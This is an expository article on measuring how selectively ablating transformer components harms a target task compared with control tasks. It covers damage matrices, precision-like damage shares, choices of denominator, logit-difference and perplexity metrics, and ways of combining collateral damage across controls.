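# Measuring how selectively an ablation harms a neural network's target task

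## Ablation experiments and the problem of side effects

An ablation experiment switches off part of a neural network and measures what the network can no longer do. Researchers use such experiments to find out which parts a given ability depends on. Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare the method to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer that a brain region is involved in producing a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. However, removing a part that everything in the network depends on will also ruin the ability under study, so a large drop in that ability does not show that the part is specific to it. A useful measure has to account for both the intended damage and the side effects.

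### The parts that researchers switch off

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. These vectors form the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared communication channel. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the stream equals the initial token vectors plus everything earlier layers added.

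Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over positions in the text and uses them to carry information from one position to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block applies the same nonlinear transformation at every position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Inside the block, the vector is expanded into a longer list of intermediate numbers, each of which is a neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead use learned features, which are patterns of activity that a separate algorithm extracts and that tend to match one concept each. Here, "component" means any of these units.

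In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied language models with roughly two to four billion parameters and counted 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks per model, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

A mask is the set of components that an experimenter switches off together. The experimenter leaves the network's weights unchanged and runs the model as usual, but overwrites the output of each masked component before the rest of the computation can use it. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that for a single attention head, it matters where the overwriting happens. In GPT-2, a small early language model, each layer first computes its heads' outputs separately and then mixes them in one projection. Overwriting values after the mixing deletes a slice of all the heads' combined output rather than the output of any one head.

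There are several choices for the replacement value:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a sample of inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, took this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on a different, randomly drawn input.

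Zeroing deletes everything the component contributes. Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that the other two methods delete only the information that varies across the sample and keep what is constant. For instance, if every prompt in the sample is an addition problem, the average output can still indicate that the prompt is about addition, but the particular numbers are lost. Each method also has its own artefacts, which can change the score.

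### Target tasks, control tasks and the damage matrix

The target task is the one the masked components are supposed to serve. A control task is one the model should still be able to do after masking if the components are specific to the target. The experimenter measures the model's performance on each task with and without the mask, and the difference is the damage. A damage matrix collects the results, with one row per mask and one column per task. In the invented example below, arithmetic is the target and the unmasked model scores 80% on all three tasks. Each cell shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

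| Mask | Arithmetic (target) | Translation (control) | Reading comprehension (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 58 |

Both masks reduce arithmetic accuracy by 60 points. Mask A seems to contain components that arithmetic needs and the other tasks hardly use. Mask B could contain almost anything that all three tasks require, such as the components that turn an internal result into a readable answer. Arithmetic accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two masks, and a larger drop would not help, since a mask that destroyed the model outright would produce the largest drop.

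Both patterns occur in real models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, for heads that mathematics depends on. They zeroed the five heads ranked highest by their search on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Averaged over three runs of the search, accuracy fell by 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic benchmark and by an average of 1.0 point on four general benchmarks. They also found what they call universal heads. Zeroing one of these, in the model's second layer, lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code generation and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The model's output had broken down generally. On programming problems, it kept returning the same function for testing whether a number is prime, whatever the question was.

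Ranking masks only by their effect on mathematics would have put that single universal head above the five specific ones. How selective the head appears also depends on the control tasks. Bair and colleagues tested it on two further abilities, swearing and rhyming, and average performance on them rose by 0.3 points. If those had been the only controls, the head would have looked almost entirely specific to mathematics.

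Li and Subramani raise the general concern that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. They tested this on circuits, which are sets of components that an automatic method identifies as responsible for a task. Across five models and six tasks, they ablated each task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the accuracy lost. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, under one of their two selection methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The problem therefore extends beyond a few odd heads, and it seems to depend heavily on how finely one divides the network.

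Their comparison runs down a column of the damage matrix, measuring one task under several masks. The comparison of arithmetic with translation under mask A runs along a row, since it measures several tasks under one mask. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions because some tasks are fragile. If arithmetic lost 60 points under almost any mask of that size, the row for mask A would look selective even if the components in mask A had no special role. The column would reveal this, provided that it includes masks made of random components.

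An ablation can also have a real effect on the target task when it is doubtful that the effect is specific to that task. Huang picked the five heads of GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt the copying of a repeated word sequence, and measured their effect again on fresh examples. The average effect per head was 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability, used here to measure how much confidence the model lost in the right answer), against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads also hurt copying more than it hurt an addition task, but the difference was 0.139 nats in the first run, which chance could produce fairly easily (p = 0.078), and 0.056 in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The results therefore support the claim that these heads matter for copying, but give little support to the claim that they matter for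 copying in particular.

### Precision, recall and F1

The standard scores for classifiers are a natural model for measuring selectivity, because a classifier should also pick out the right items and only those. For example, a spam filter might sort 100 messages, of which 20 are spam. Of the 25 messages it flags, 15 are spam (true positives) and 10 are legitimate (false positives). It misses the other 5 spam messages (false negatives) and leaves the other 70 legitimate ones alone (true negatives).

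Recall is the share of the spam that the filter caught: 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75. Precision is the share of the flagged messages that really were spam: 15 / (15 + 10) = 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) note in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* that the harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two values. It is also zero whenever either value is zero. These properties help F1 guard against extreme strategies. A filter that flagged all 100 messages would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average would be 0.60, but F1 is only 0.33. Hand and colleagues are also somewhat uneasy that precision and recall each estimate a probability, while their harmonic mean is not the probability of anything. F1 does not include true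 negatives, so correctly leaving another thousand legitimate messages unflagged would not change it.

In ablation, recall is the share of the target ability that the mask removed, and precision is the share of the damage that fell on the target task. A mask that wrecks the whole model corresponds to the filter that flags every message. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that comes close to precision. It divides the absolute effect on the target by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and all the controls. For the invented masks, the score is 60 / 63 ≈ 0.95 for A and 60 / 173 ≈ 0.35 for B. Damage spread evenly across the three tasks would score 0.33, so mask B is barely distinguishable from indiscriminate harm.

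The analogy is loose, however, because a message is either flagged or not, and either spam or not, whereas damage comes in degrees and has no true or false positives. Ablation scores use rates of loss per task because counts would depend on how many questions the test has for each task. If "false positives" were the questions that the model gets wrong only under the mask, doubling the number of translation questions would double them, although the mask did the same thing to the model. Damage can also be negative, which a count cannot. In one of the Qwen models that Bair and colleagues tested, zeroing a single head lowered the mathematics score by 40.5 points and raised the average for swearing and rhyming by 21.3. The score of Barez and colleagues would treat that gain as a side effect equal to a loss of the same size, though whether it should is debatable.

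Another measure of side effects is retention, the share of control performance that survives the ablation. It is easy to confuse with precision, which is the target's share of the damage. In the classifier example, the counterpart of retention is the share of legitimate messages that the filter leaves alone, 70 / 80. Statisticians call this specificity, a narrower use of the word than the one in interpretability. If a mask does nothing, retention is perfect but precision is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

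In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied interventions that alter how a model internally represents one property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. They scored how thoroughly the targeted property had changed and how little the other properties had, then took the harmonic mean of the two scores, citing F1 as the precedent. An intervention that does nothing leaves the other properties intact but also leaves the target unchanged, so its harmonic mean is low. The choice between formulas of this kind can change which mask scores best, so they need a separate discussion.

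### Three meanings of "selectivity"

Canby and colleagues call their measure of survival "selectivity" and warn in a footnote that others use the word differently. The word has at least three uses in the literature, and only one concerns the side effects of an ablation.

In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal vectors. High accuracy may mean that the vectors encode the property, or only that the probe was powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a "control task", in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that the probe could only memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A simple linear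 probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. A good probe should fail this kind of control task, whereas in an ablation experiment the control task is a real one that the masked model should still pass.

In the second use, selectivity is a neuron's preference for some inputs over others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience for image classifiers:

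selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class of images that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. The index measures when a neuron is active, not whether the network relies on it. When Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time, the index predicted the damage poorly, with a correlation of 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks for the CIFAR-10 image set, where the more selective units tended to matter less. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly reports that removing class-selective neurons from a fully trained image network, ResNet-50, hurt accuracy less than removing random ones.

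In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) offer a partial explanation. They sorted the units of four image networks by preference and by overall activity, then ablated them in groups. The groups that did the most damage were generally both highly selective and highly active. Selectivity alone does not distinguish these units from those that prefer the right class but contribute little to the result.

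In its third use, "selectivity" is causal and means how much more a mask harms the target task than the control tasks. Many papers, including those by Barez and colleagues and by Li and Subramani, call this specificity. It depends on both the mask and the chosen tasks, and one can only establish it by intervening. A neuron that fires only for pictures of dogs has the highest possible preference index, but it has no causal selectivity for dogs if removing it leaves the recognition of dogs unchanged.

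## Target damage and the choice of denominator

Target damage, T, is the ablation counterpart of recall. Calculating it requires deciding what counts as the whole ability. Collateral damage, C, requires the same decision for each control task. These choices can change whether a mask looks selective or indiscriminate.

### Four ways to express a drop

Suppose that a model scores b on a task before the ablation and m with the mask in place. Let c be the score that guessing would earn. Let f be the score when the experimenter ablates every candidate component, meaning every component that was eligible for the mask. The drop can then take four forms:

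- Raw drop: b − m
- Drop relative to the baseline: (b − m) / b
- Drop relative to above-chance performance: (b − m) / (b − c)
- Drop relative to full ablation: (b − m) / (b − f)

The raw drop in score needs no assumptions, and it is a fair way to compare masks on one task because they all start from the same baseline. It is less reliable for comparing tasks, because a model can lose 90 points on a task where it starts at 90% but only 30 on one where it starts at 30%. Tasks that the model does badly therefore tend to look robust.

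Dividing by the baseline corrects for this, because a task whose performance falls to zero scores 1 wherever it started. For one of their models, Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani reported the gap between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits, both with and without this division. For circuits made of neurons, the average gap was 26.0 percentage points, or 29.7% of baseline accuracy. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, it was 0.4 points but −0.2% of baseline accuracy, so its sign depended on the denominator.

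Dividing the drop in accuracy by the baseline accuracy gives the model credit for answers it could have guessed. On a test with four options, a fall from 90% to 25%, which is chance, is a complete loss of the ability, but the score is only 65 / 90 = 0.72. An example from outside ablation shows how large the distortion can be. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that give each position in a sequence one of two equally likely labels. He calculated that a predictor could reach an accuracy of 0.976 using the whole sequence, but at most 0.548 using only nine positions. The second accuracy is 56% of the first, but only 10% of it after subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing from both.

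With the third denominator, T = 1 means the masked model does no better than guessing. The score from guessing can be hard to determine because it depends on how the model guesses. Uniform guesses on a yes/no test score 50%, but if 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a broken model that always answers "yes" scores 60%. For tasks with free-form answers, such as arithmetic, chance is usually close to zero, so the second and third denominators are nearly equal.

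Full ablation is a useful reference when the candidates make up only part of the network. Suppose an experimenter searches only the attention heads, and zeroing all of them lowers task accuracy from 90% to 70%. A mask that lowers accuracy by 18 points then has T = 18 / 20 = 0.9. It removes most of what the heads contribute, but the model's accuracy is still 72%. T = 1 therefore does not mean that the model has lost the ability, since its accuracy would still be 70%.

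Researchers often use a similar denominator in activation patching, where they copy a component's output from one run of the model into another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran a model on an altered prompt, restored one component's output from the original prompt, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They divided this recovery by the gap between the original and altered runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. *A Implies B* (2024) calibrates its scores similarly.

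The full-ablation reference has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson replaced components of GPT-2 small with the constants that did the least harm, and for the median component the damage was only 11.1% of the damage from zeroing. The mask and the reference should therefore use the same replacement. Second, some components lower performance on the task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that certain attention heads do this consistently, so disrupting them improves performance. A mask that leaves such heads in place can do more damage than ablating every candidate, which makes T greater than 1.

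### One experiment under four denominators

Suppose a mask lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% on a target task and from 30% to 25% on a control task. Chance accuracy is 0% on the target, which has free-form answers, and 25% on the control, which is a multiple-choice test with four options. For the last row of the table, suppose also that ablating every candidate would lower accuracy to 10% on the target and 25% on the control. The damage share, T / (T + C), is the counterpart of precision and equals 0.5 when the damage to both tasks is equal.

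| Denominator | Target damage (T) | Collateral damage (C) | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (points) | 40 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Baseline | 40 / 90 = 0.44 | 5 / 30 = 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Baseline minus chance | 40 / 90 = 0.44 | 5 / 5 = 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Baseline minus full ablation | 40 / 80 = 0.50 | 5 / 5 = 1.00 | 0.33 |

The mask looks highly selective when damage is measured in points (a damage share of 0.89) and unselective when it is measured relative to performance above chance (0.31). Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the control task, which had only 5 points above chance to lose. A 5-point drop was about the worst it could show, so the share of 0.89 is weak evidence that the mask spared it. The share of 0.31 is not much stronger evidence, because it depends on that 5-point margin, which could be partly sampling error.

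If the control had started at 85% and fallen to 80%, the damage shares would be similar: 0.89 in points, 0.88 relative to the baseline and 0.84 above chance. When the model is well above chance on every task, the first three denominators often lead to the same conclusion. The above-chance version then seems the best default for accuracy, because its 0 and 1 both have a clear meaning. Publishing the raw scores as well lets readers calculate the others.

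### Weak baselines and damage above 1

The above-chance denominator becomes unstable as the baseline approaches chance. If the control in the example had 200 questions, the number Li and Subramani used for each task, the standard error at 30% accuracy would be 3.2 points. The true margin above chance could plausibly be from zero to about 11 points, so the same 5-point drop could mean losing all of that margin or less than half of it. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 8,400 questions.

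In one of Li and Subramani's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored 51% on logic problems with two possible answers. A fall to 50% would be a 2% loss as a share of the baseline score, but a 100% loss as a share of the margin above chance. On 200 questions, it would mean two fewer correct answers. Li and Subramani give little weight to the small effects they found on this task. They also found their damage score hard to interpret when they followed another model through training, because its accuracy was around chance for most of that period. It is safer to set a minimum margin above chance before running any ablation, and to exclude tasks that fall short of it.

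Scores can also go beyond the reference. If the control falls from 30% to 20%, its above-chance damage is 10 / 5 = 2, although a model cannot lose more than all of an ability. Accuracy below chance usually has some other cause, such as a preference for one wrong option, answers in an unusable format, or sampling error. A model that got every yes/no question wrong would in fact still be separating the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Without a limit, this one control would count as much in an average as two controls that the model had lost completely. The usual remedy is a cap:

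T = min(1, (b − m) / (b − c))

The same cap applies to C. It biases averages slightly downwards because it removes errors above 1 but keeps those below. It also hides differences between masks that have all reached 1, so the uncapped values are worth reporting too.

A score can exceed 1 even when it is divided by the baseline. Li and Subramani's score, which measures the drop from the accuracy under a random mask, reached 1.03 in one case. This can happen only if the random mask raised accuracy above the baseline.

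### Floors and ceilings

Changing the denominator cannot recover damage that the test did not detect, and a task already at chance is at its floor. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered none of the addition questions correctly even before the ablation, so accuracy on this control could not have fallen under any mask. When a control is at its floor, any mask that hurts the target will look selective.

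A stable control score is informative only if the score could have fallen. One way to check this is to show that another intervention lowers it. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), mean ablation had no clear effect on the control task, but zeroing one MLP block, a harsher intervention, reduced control accuracy by 0.22. The control score therefore had room to fall under mean ablation.

Ceilings are harder to notice because accuracy records only whether the right answer comes first. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the right answer's lead in logits can shrink a great deal without any change in accuracy. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes two combinations of model and task in which the ablation narrowed this lead but the right answer almost always stayed on top. A score based on accuracy would have put target damage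 near zero. The paper suggests that large models with redundant components may often behave this way, and recommends reporting the change in logits together with accuracy.

Probabilities also have a floor, which limited what Zhang and Nanda could detect when they looked for two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had shown to hurt performance. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. On the altered prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They found both heads when they measured the difference in logits, but only one when they measured probability. With stronger alterations, which reduced the probability to about 0.0005, they still found both heads using the difference in logits but neither using probability.

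### Accuracy, log-probability and logit difference

The main alternatives to accuracy are log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The table below shows why they can disagree. It assumes only two possible answers and a mask that always reduces the logit difference by 2.

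| Probability of the right answer | Accuracy | Loss of log-probability (nats) | Loss of logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.93 | Right → right | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.70 → 0.24 | Right → wrong | 1.07 | 2 |
| 0.10 → 0.015 | Wrong → wrong | 1.91 | 2 |

Accuracy changes only in the middle case, while log-probability changes in all three, though barely in the first. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 but raises the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. An ablation that reversed this change would have a large effect inside the model but almost none on log-probability.

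Log-probability is still useful when accuracy is near its ceiling, provided that the model is not close to certain. On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time, but its average log-probability was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44, so an ablation could still lower the model's confidence a lot.

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Transformer components add their outputs together, so a component can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on probability depends on the starting point. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises both answers' logits equally. For example, if the two answers are "Mary" and "John", a head that promotes names in general doesn't change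 the difference.

Logit difference can miss damage to the target task because it doesn't change when a mask lowers the logits of both answers equally. For example, a mask might make the model fail by stopping it from recognising that a name should come next, yet leave Mary's lead over John intact. The difference can also increase if a mask damages the wrong answer more than the right one, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer separately. Comparisons between models need further care because the scale of the logits varies, which is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also reports probabilities.

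The outcome measure also affects which denominators make sense. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the fractional decrease in logit difference, which is the drop relative to the baseline. A logit difference of zero means the model has no preference between the two answers, so the baseline and above-chance denominators are the same. The fraction exceeds 1 when the model prefers the wrong answer, so the cap is needed here too.

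Dividing a rise in loss by the baseline loss works much less well, because a better model has a smaller baseline loss and so gets a larger ratio for the same damage. (The loss on an answer is its negative log-probability.) In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), ablating the neurons associated with one construct raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than ablating random sets of the same size did. The baseline loss was 0.088 nats, so the ratio is about 68.

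For a multiple-choice task, the loss from guessing is a more sensible reference. It is 1.39 nats with four equally likely options. The denominator is then the guessing loss minus the baseline loss. A masked model that is confidently wrong can have a higher loss than guessing, and the cap covers this case too.

### Perplexity across tasks and languages

Many studies measure damage on ordinary text instead of questions with right answers. They often use perplexity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood, or e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

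Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to six languages and their associated cultures. They zeroed each group of neurons and presented the results as a damage matrix, in which every cell is a change in perplexity. Cells in the same row are hard to compare because the change depends on the starting perplexity. If a mask raises the average loss by 0.5 nats on two sets of text, perplexity grows by a factor of 1.65 on both. But a perplexity of 5 rises by 3.2, while a perplexity of 50 rises by 32, so the second set looks ten times as damaged despite the same increase in loss per token.

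Using the rise in loss itself avoids this problem. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare seven languages. For example, altering the Llama-3.1-8B neurons that its method assigned to English raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3.

Loss per token still depends on how the model divides text into tokens. If a passage has two translations, one of 100 tokens and one of 200, and a mask adds 50 nats to the total loss on each, the loss per token rises by 0.5 nats for the first and 0.25 for the second. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces the usual solution to a principle Mielke stated in 2019, that the denominator should not depend on how the text is split. Bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text,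 meets this condition.

Bytes are not equivalent across languages either. According to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), the standard encoding uses one byte for a basic Latin character, two or three for Cyrillic, Arabic or Devanagari, and three or four for Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The same total damage can therefore look smaller per byte in Russian than in English because the Russian text takes up more bytes. Using translations of the same passages removes differences in topic, but *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that their perplexities are still not comparable because the texts follow different statistical distributions.

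Comparisons down a column avoid most of these difficulties because they use one text under several masks. Dividing the rise in loss under a mask by the rise on the same text under full ablation also helps, because the number of tokens or bytes cancels out. The result is the share of the candidates' contribution that the mask removes in each language. Comparing these shares across a row no longer depends on the arbitrary units, but it still requires assuming that full ablation does equally serious harm in every language.

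### Putting unlike metrics on one scale

The problem is more severe when every task has its own metric. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, studied two models that take both images and text as input, and tested them on four tasks using the same 12,000 images:

- Visual question answering, scored by accuracy, with partial credit when only some of ten human annotators gave the same answer.
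- Reading text in images, scored by ANLS, which measures how closely the transcription matches the correct characters.
- Captioning, scored by BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences the caption shares with human captions.
- Retrieval, scored by NDCG@5, which rewards the model for ranking the correct caption near the top of a list.

For each task, they masked the 1% of MLP neurons that their method ranked as most important, then divided the resulting drop in score by the unmasked score. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models, were as follows.

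| Task | Unmasked score | Masked score | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.652 | 0.474 | 17.8 | 27.3% |
| Reading text | 0.576 | 0.467 | 10.9 | 19.0% |
| Captioning | 0.129 | 0.103 | 2.5 | 19.8% |
| Retrieval | 0.933 | 0.864 | 6.9 | 7.4% |

Captioning loses the fewest points, but in relative terms it loses more than reading text and far more than retrieval. The relative comparison is probably fairer, since a BLEU score that starts at 0.129 cannot fall by 17.8 points. However, it depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt.

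The first assumption behind the relative drop is that a useless model would score zero. In the retrieval task, the model ranked 50 captions, one of which was correct. Random ordering would score about 0.06 on NDCG@5, and correcting for this raises the relative drop only from 7.4% to 7.9%. The correction could matter more in question answering, where some answers are easy to guess. If guessing without looking at the image scored a hypothetical 0.25, the drop would be 44% of above-chance performance instead of 27% of the full score.

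The second assumption is that equal percentage losses represent equal damage, but a 20% loss on one metric has no fixed equivalent on another. BLEU can fall because a caption has become wrong or because it uses different words from the human captions. ANLS gives partial credit for a slightly garbled transcription but none once the errors pass a threshold. With NDCG@5, moving the correct caption from first to second place lowers the score for that image by 37%, while moving it from sixth to fiftieth doesn't change it.

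Measuring drops in points instead of relative to the baseline score can change which task a mask appears to target. Wang and colleagues also masked the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for all four tasks. In LLaVA, the largest relative drop was in captioning, at 3.9%, compared with 1.2% for retrieval. Converted to points, the captioning drop was only 0.5, and the largest drop was in retrieval, at 1.1. In the other model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captioning again had the largest relative drop, but question answering lost the most points.

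By contrast, the evidence that the method finds important neurons does not depend on the denominator. On question answering in LLaVA, ablating the neurons it selected caused a relative drop of 27.3%, compared with 11.3% for the best of three rankings based on neuron activity. Both figures come from the same task, metric and baseline, so their order would be the same if the drops were given in points.

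## Collateral damage and the choice of control tasks

Collateral damage (C) needs a denominator, as target damage (T) does, but it also involves two decisions that T does not. The experimenter has to choose which tasks count as controls and, since most experiments have several, how to combine their losses. The choice of tasks can matter more than any formula.

### Retention and damage share

Retention and damage share both depend on C. Retention, 1 − C, measures how much of the model's other performance survived, while damage share, T / (T + C), measures how much of the damage fell on the target task. The hypothetical masks below show that neither measure can replace the other.

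| Mask | Target damage (T) | Collateral damage (C) | Retention | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Masks P and Q have the same damage share, but P removes 30% of the model's control performance and Q removes 2%. Masks Q and R have the same retention, although R harms the controls as much as the target. Q and R score well on retention only because they do little damage overall.

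Damage share is unreliable when both kinds of damage are small. If measurement error raised C by 0.03, the share for mask Q would fall from 0.75 to 0.55, while the share for mask P would fall only to 0.73.

Specificity, which *Evaluation* (2020) also calls inverse recall, is the classifier's counterpart of retention. If a classifier flags the same fraction of negatives, adding more negatives lowers its precision but doesn't change its specificity. The spam filter described earlier had a specificity of 0.875 and a precision of 0.60. With 800 legitimate messages instead of 80, it would flag 100 of them instead of 10. Its specificity would still be 0.875, but its precision would fall to 15 / 115 = 0.13. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, works out how precision depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. If the experimenter adds the controls'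 losses together, a damage share can similarly depend on the number of controls.

### Mean, sum and worst case

Suppose a mask has T = 0.90 and there are ten control tasks. The mask could destroy one control completely and leave the other nine untouched, or it could cause a 10% loss on all ten.

| Rule for C | One control ruined: C | Damage share | All ten lose 10%: C | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
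| Mean | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Mean retention is 0.90 in both versions, so it does not show that one ability was lost. The sum does not distinguish the versions either; only the worst case does. If the ruined control is translation, the mask contains something translation needs, regardless of the other nine results.

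Another problem with the sum is that the damage share falls whenever the experimenter adds a control that loses anything. Suppose T = 0.60 and every control loses 0.06. The summed damage share is 0.91 with one control, 0.67 with five, 0.50 with ten and 0.20 with forty, even though the mask and its effect on each task stay the same. With the mean, the share is 0.91 in all four cases.

A summed share is still usable if readers compare it with the share expected when a mask harms the target and all n controls equally, which is 1 / (n + 1). With ten controls this baseline is 0.09, so a share of 0.50 is well above it. The specificity score of Barez and colleagues sums over the controls, so its values are comparable only between experiments with the same number of controls. Summing does not work for retention, which becomes negative once ten controls lose more than 10% each.

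The worst case is more sensitive to noise than the mean. Suppose a mask harms none of the controls, but each damage estimate has a standard error of 0.05. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of ten estimates will be about 0.08 on average, and the largest of fifty about 0.11. Testing more controls therefore tends to increase the reported collateral damage, even when the mask causes none. The worst case suits a short list of well-measured controls, and *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) uses it to screen attention heads. For longer lists, it seems best to report the mean along with the name of the worst control and the damage to it.

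### Gains that hide losses

Masks sometimes improve a control task. If a mask lowers translation by 0.30 and raises summarisation by 0.30, the mean damage is zero and retention is perfect, even though the model has lost a substantial part of its translation ability. If the gain is larger than the loss, C is negative and both scores fall outside their usual range. With T = 0.50 and C = −0.10, retention is 1.10 and the damage share is 1.25.

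One remedy is to set every improvement to zero before taking the mean, which gives C = 0.15 in the translation example. Researchers in continual learning, who study how models forget old tasks while learning new ones, have a similar problem. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) sets each earlier task's gains to zero and then averages the losses. *FreeMOCA* (2026) instead takes the negative part of backward transfer, its overall score for the effect of new learning on earlier tasks. The order matters because, in an overall score, the gain on summarisation would cancel the loss on translation before the negative part was taken.

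Losses and gains can also cancel out within a task. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers before and after further training, and count answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right.

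Counting lost and gained answers is also informative for ablation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* altered the neurons it assigned to each of seven languages in turn, then tested the model in the other six on Belebele, a reading comprehension test with 900 questions per language. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy in the other languages rose by 0.02 percentage points. Over 37,800 comparisons, the model lost 153 correct answers and gained 161. SmolLM3-3B lost 228 and gained 173. This net loss was only 0.15 points, but chance would rarely produce it (p = 0.007). Across the two models, the largest loss in a single language was 2.40 points.

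These are small side effects by any standard, since even the 153 lost answers are only 0.4% of the total. Some of them are probably not damage either. If two options are almost tied, any slight disturbance can reverse their order, and lucky guesses can turn into unlucky ones. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong through guessing alone:

chance losses = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − m)

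Here, a is accuracy before the change, m is accuracy after it, and k is the number of answer options. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, the estimate is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 2% of the questions. For a model that guesses every answer on a two-option test, the estimate is 25%. This estimate is subtracted from the observed losses, and a negative result is treated as zero.

The formula assumes that the guesses before and after ablation are independent. That is doubtful for a small mask, because most of the network is unchanged and will often repeat its guess. The correction would then remove too much.

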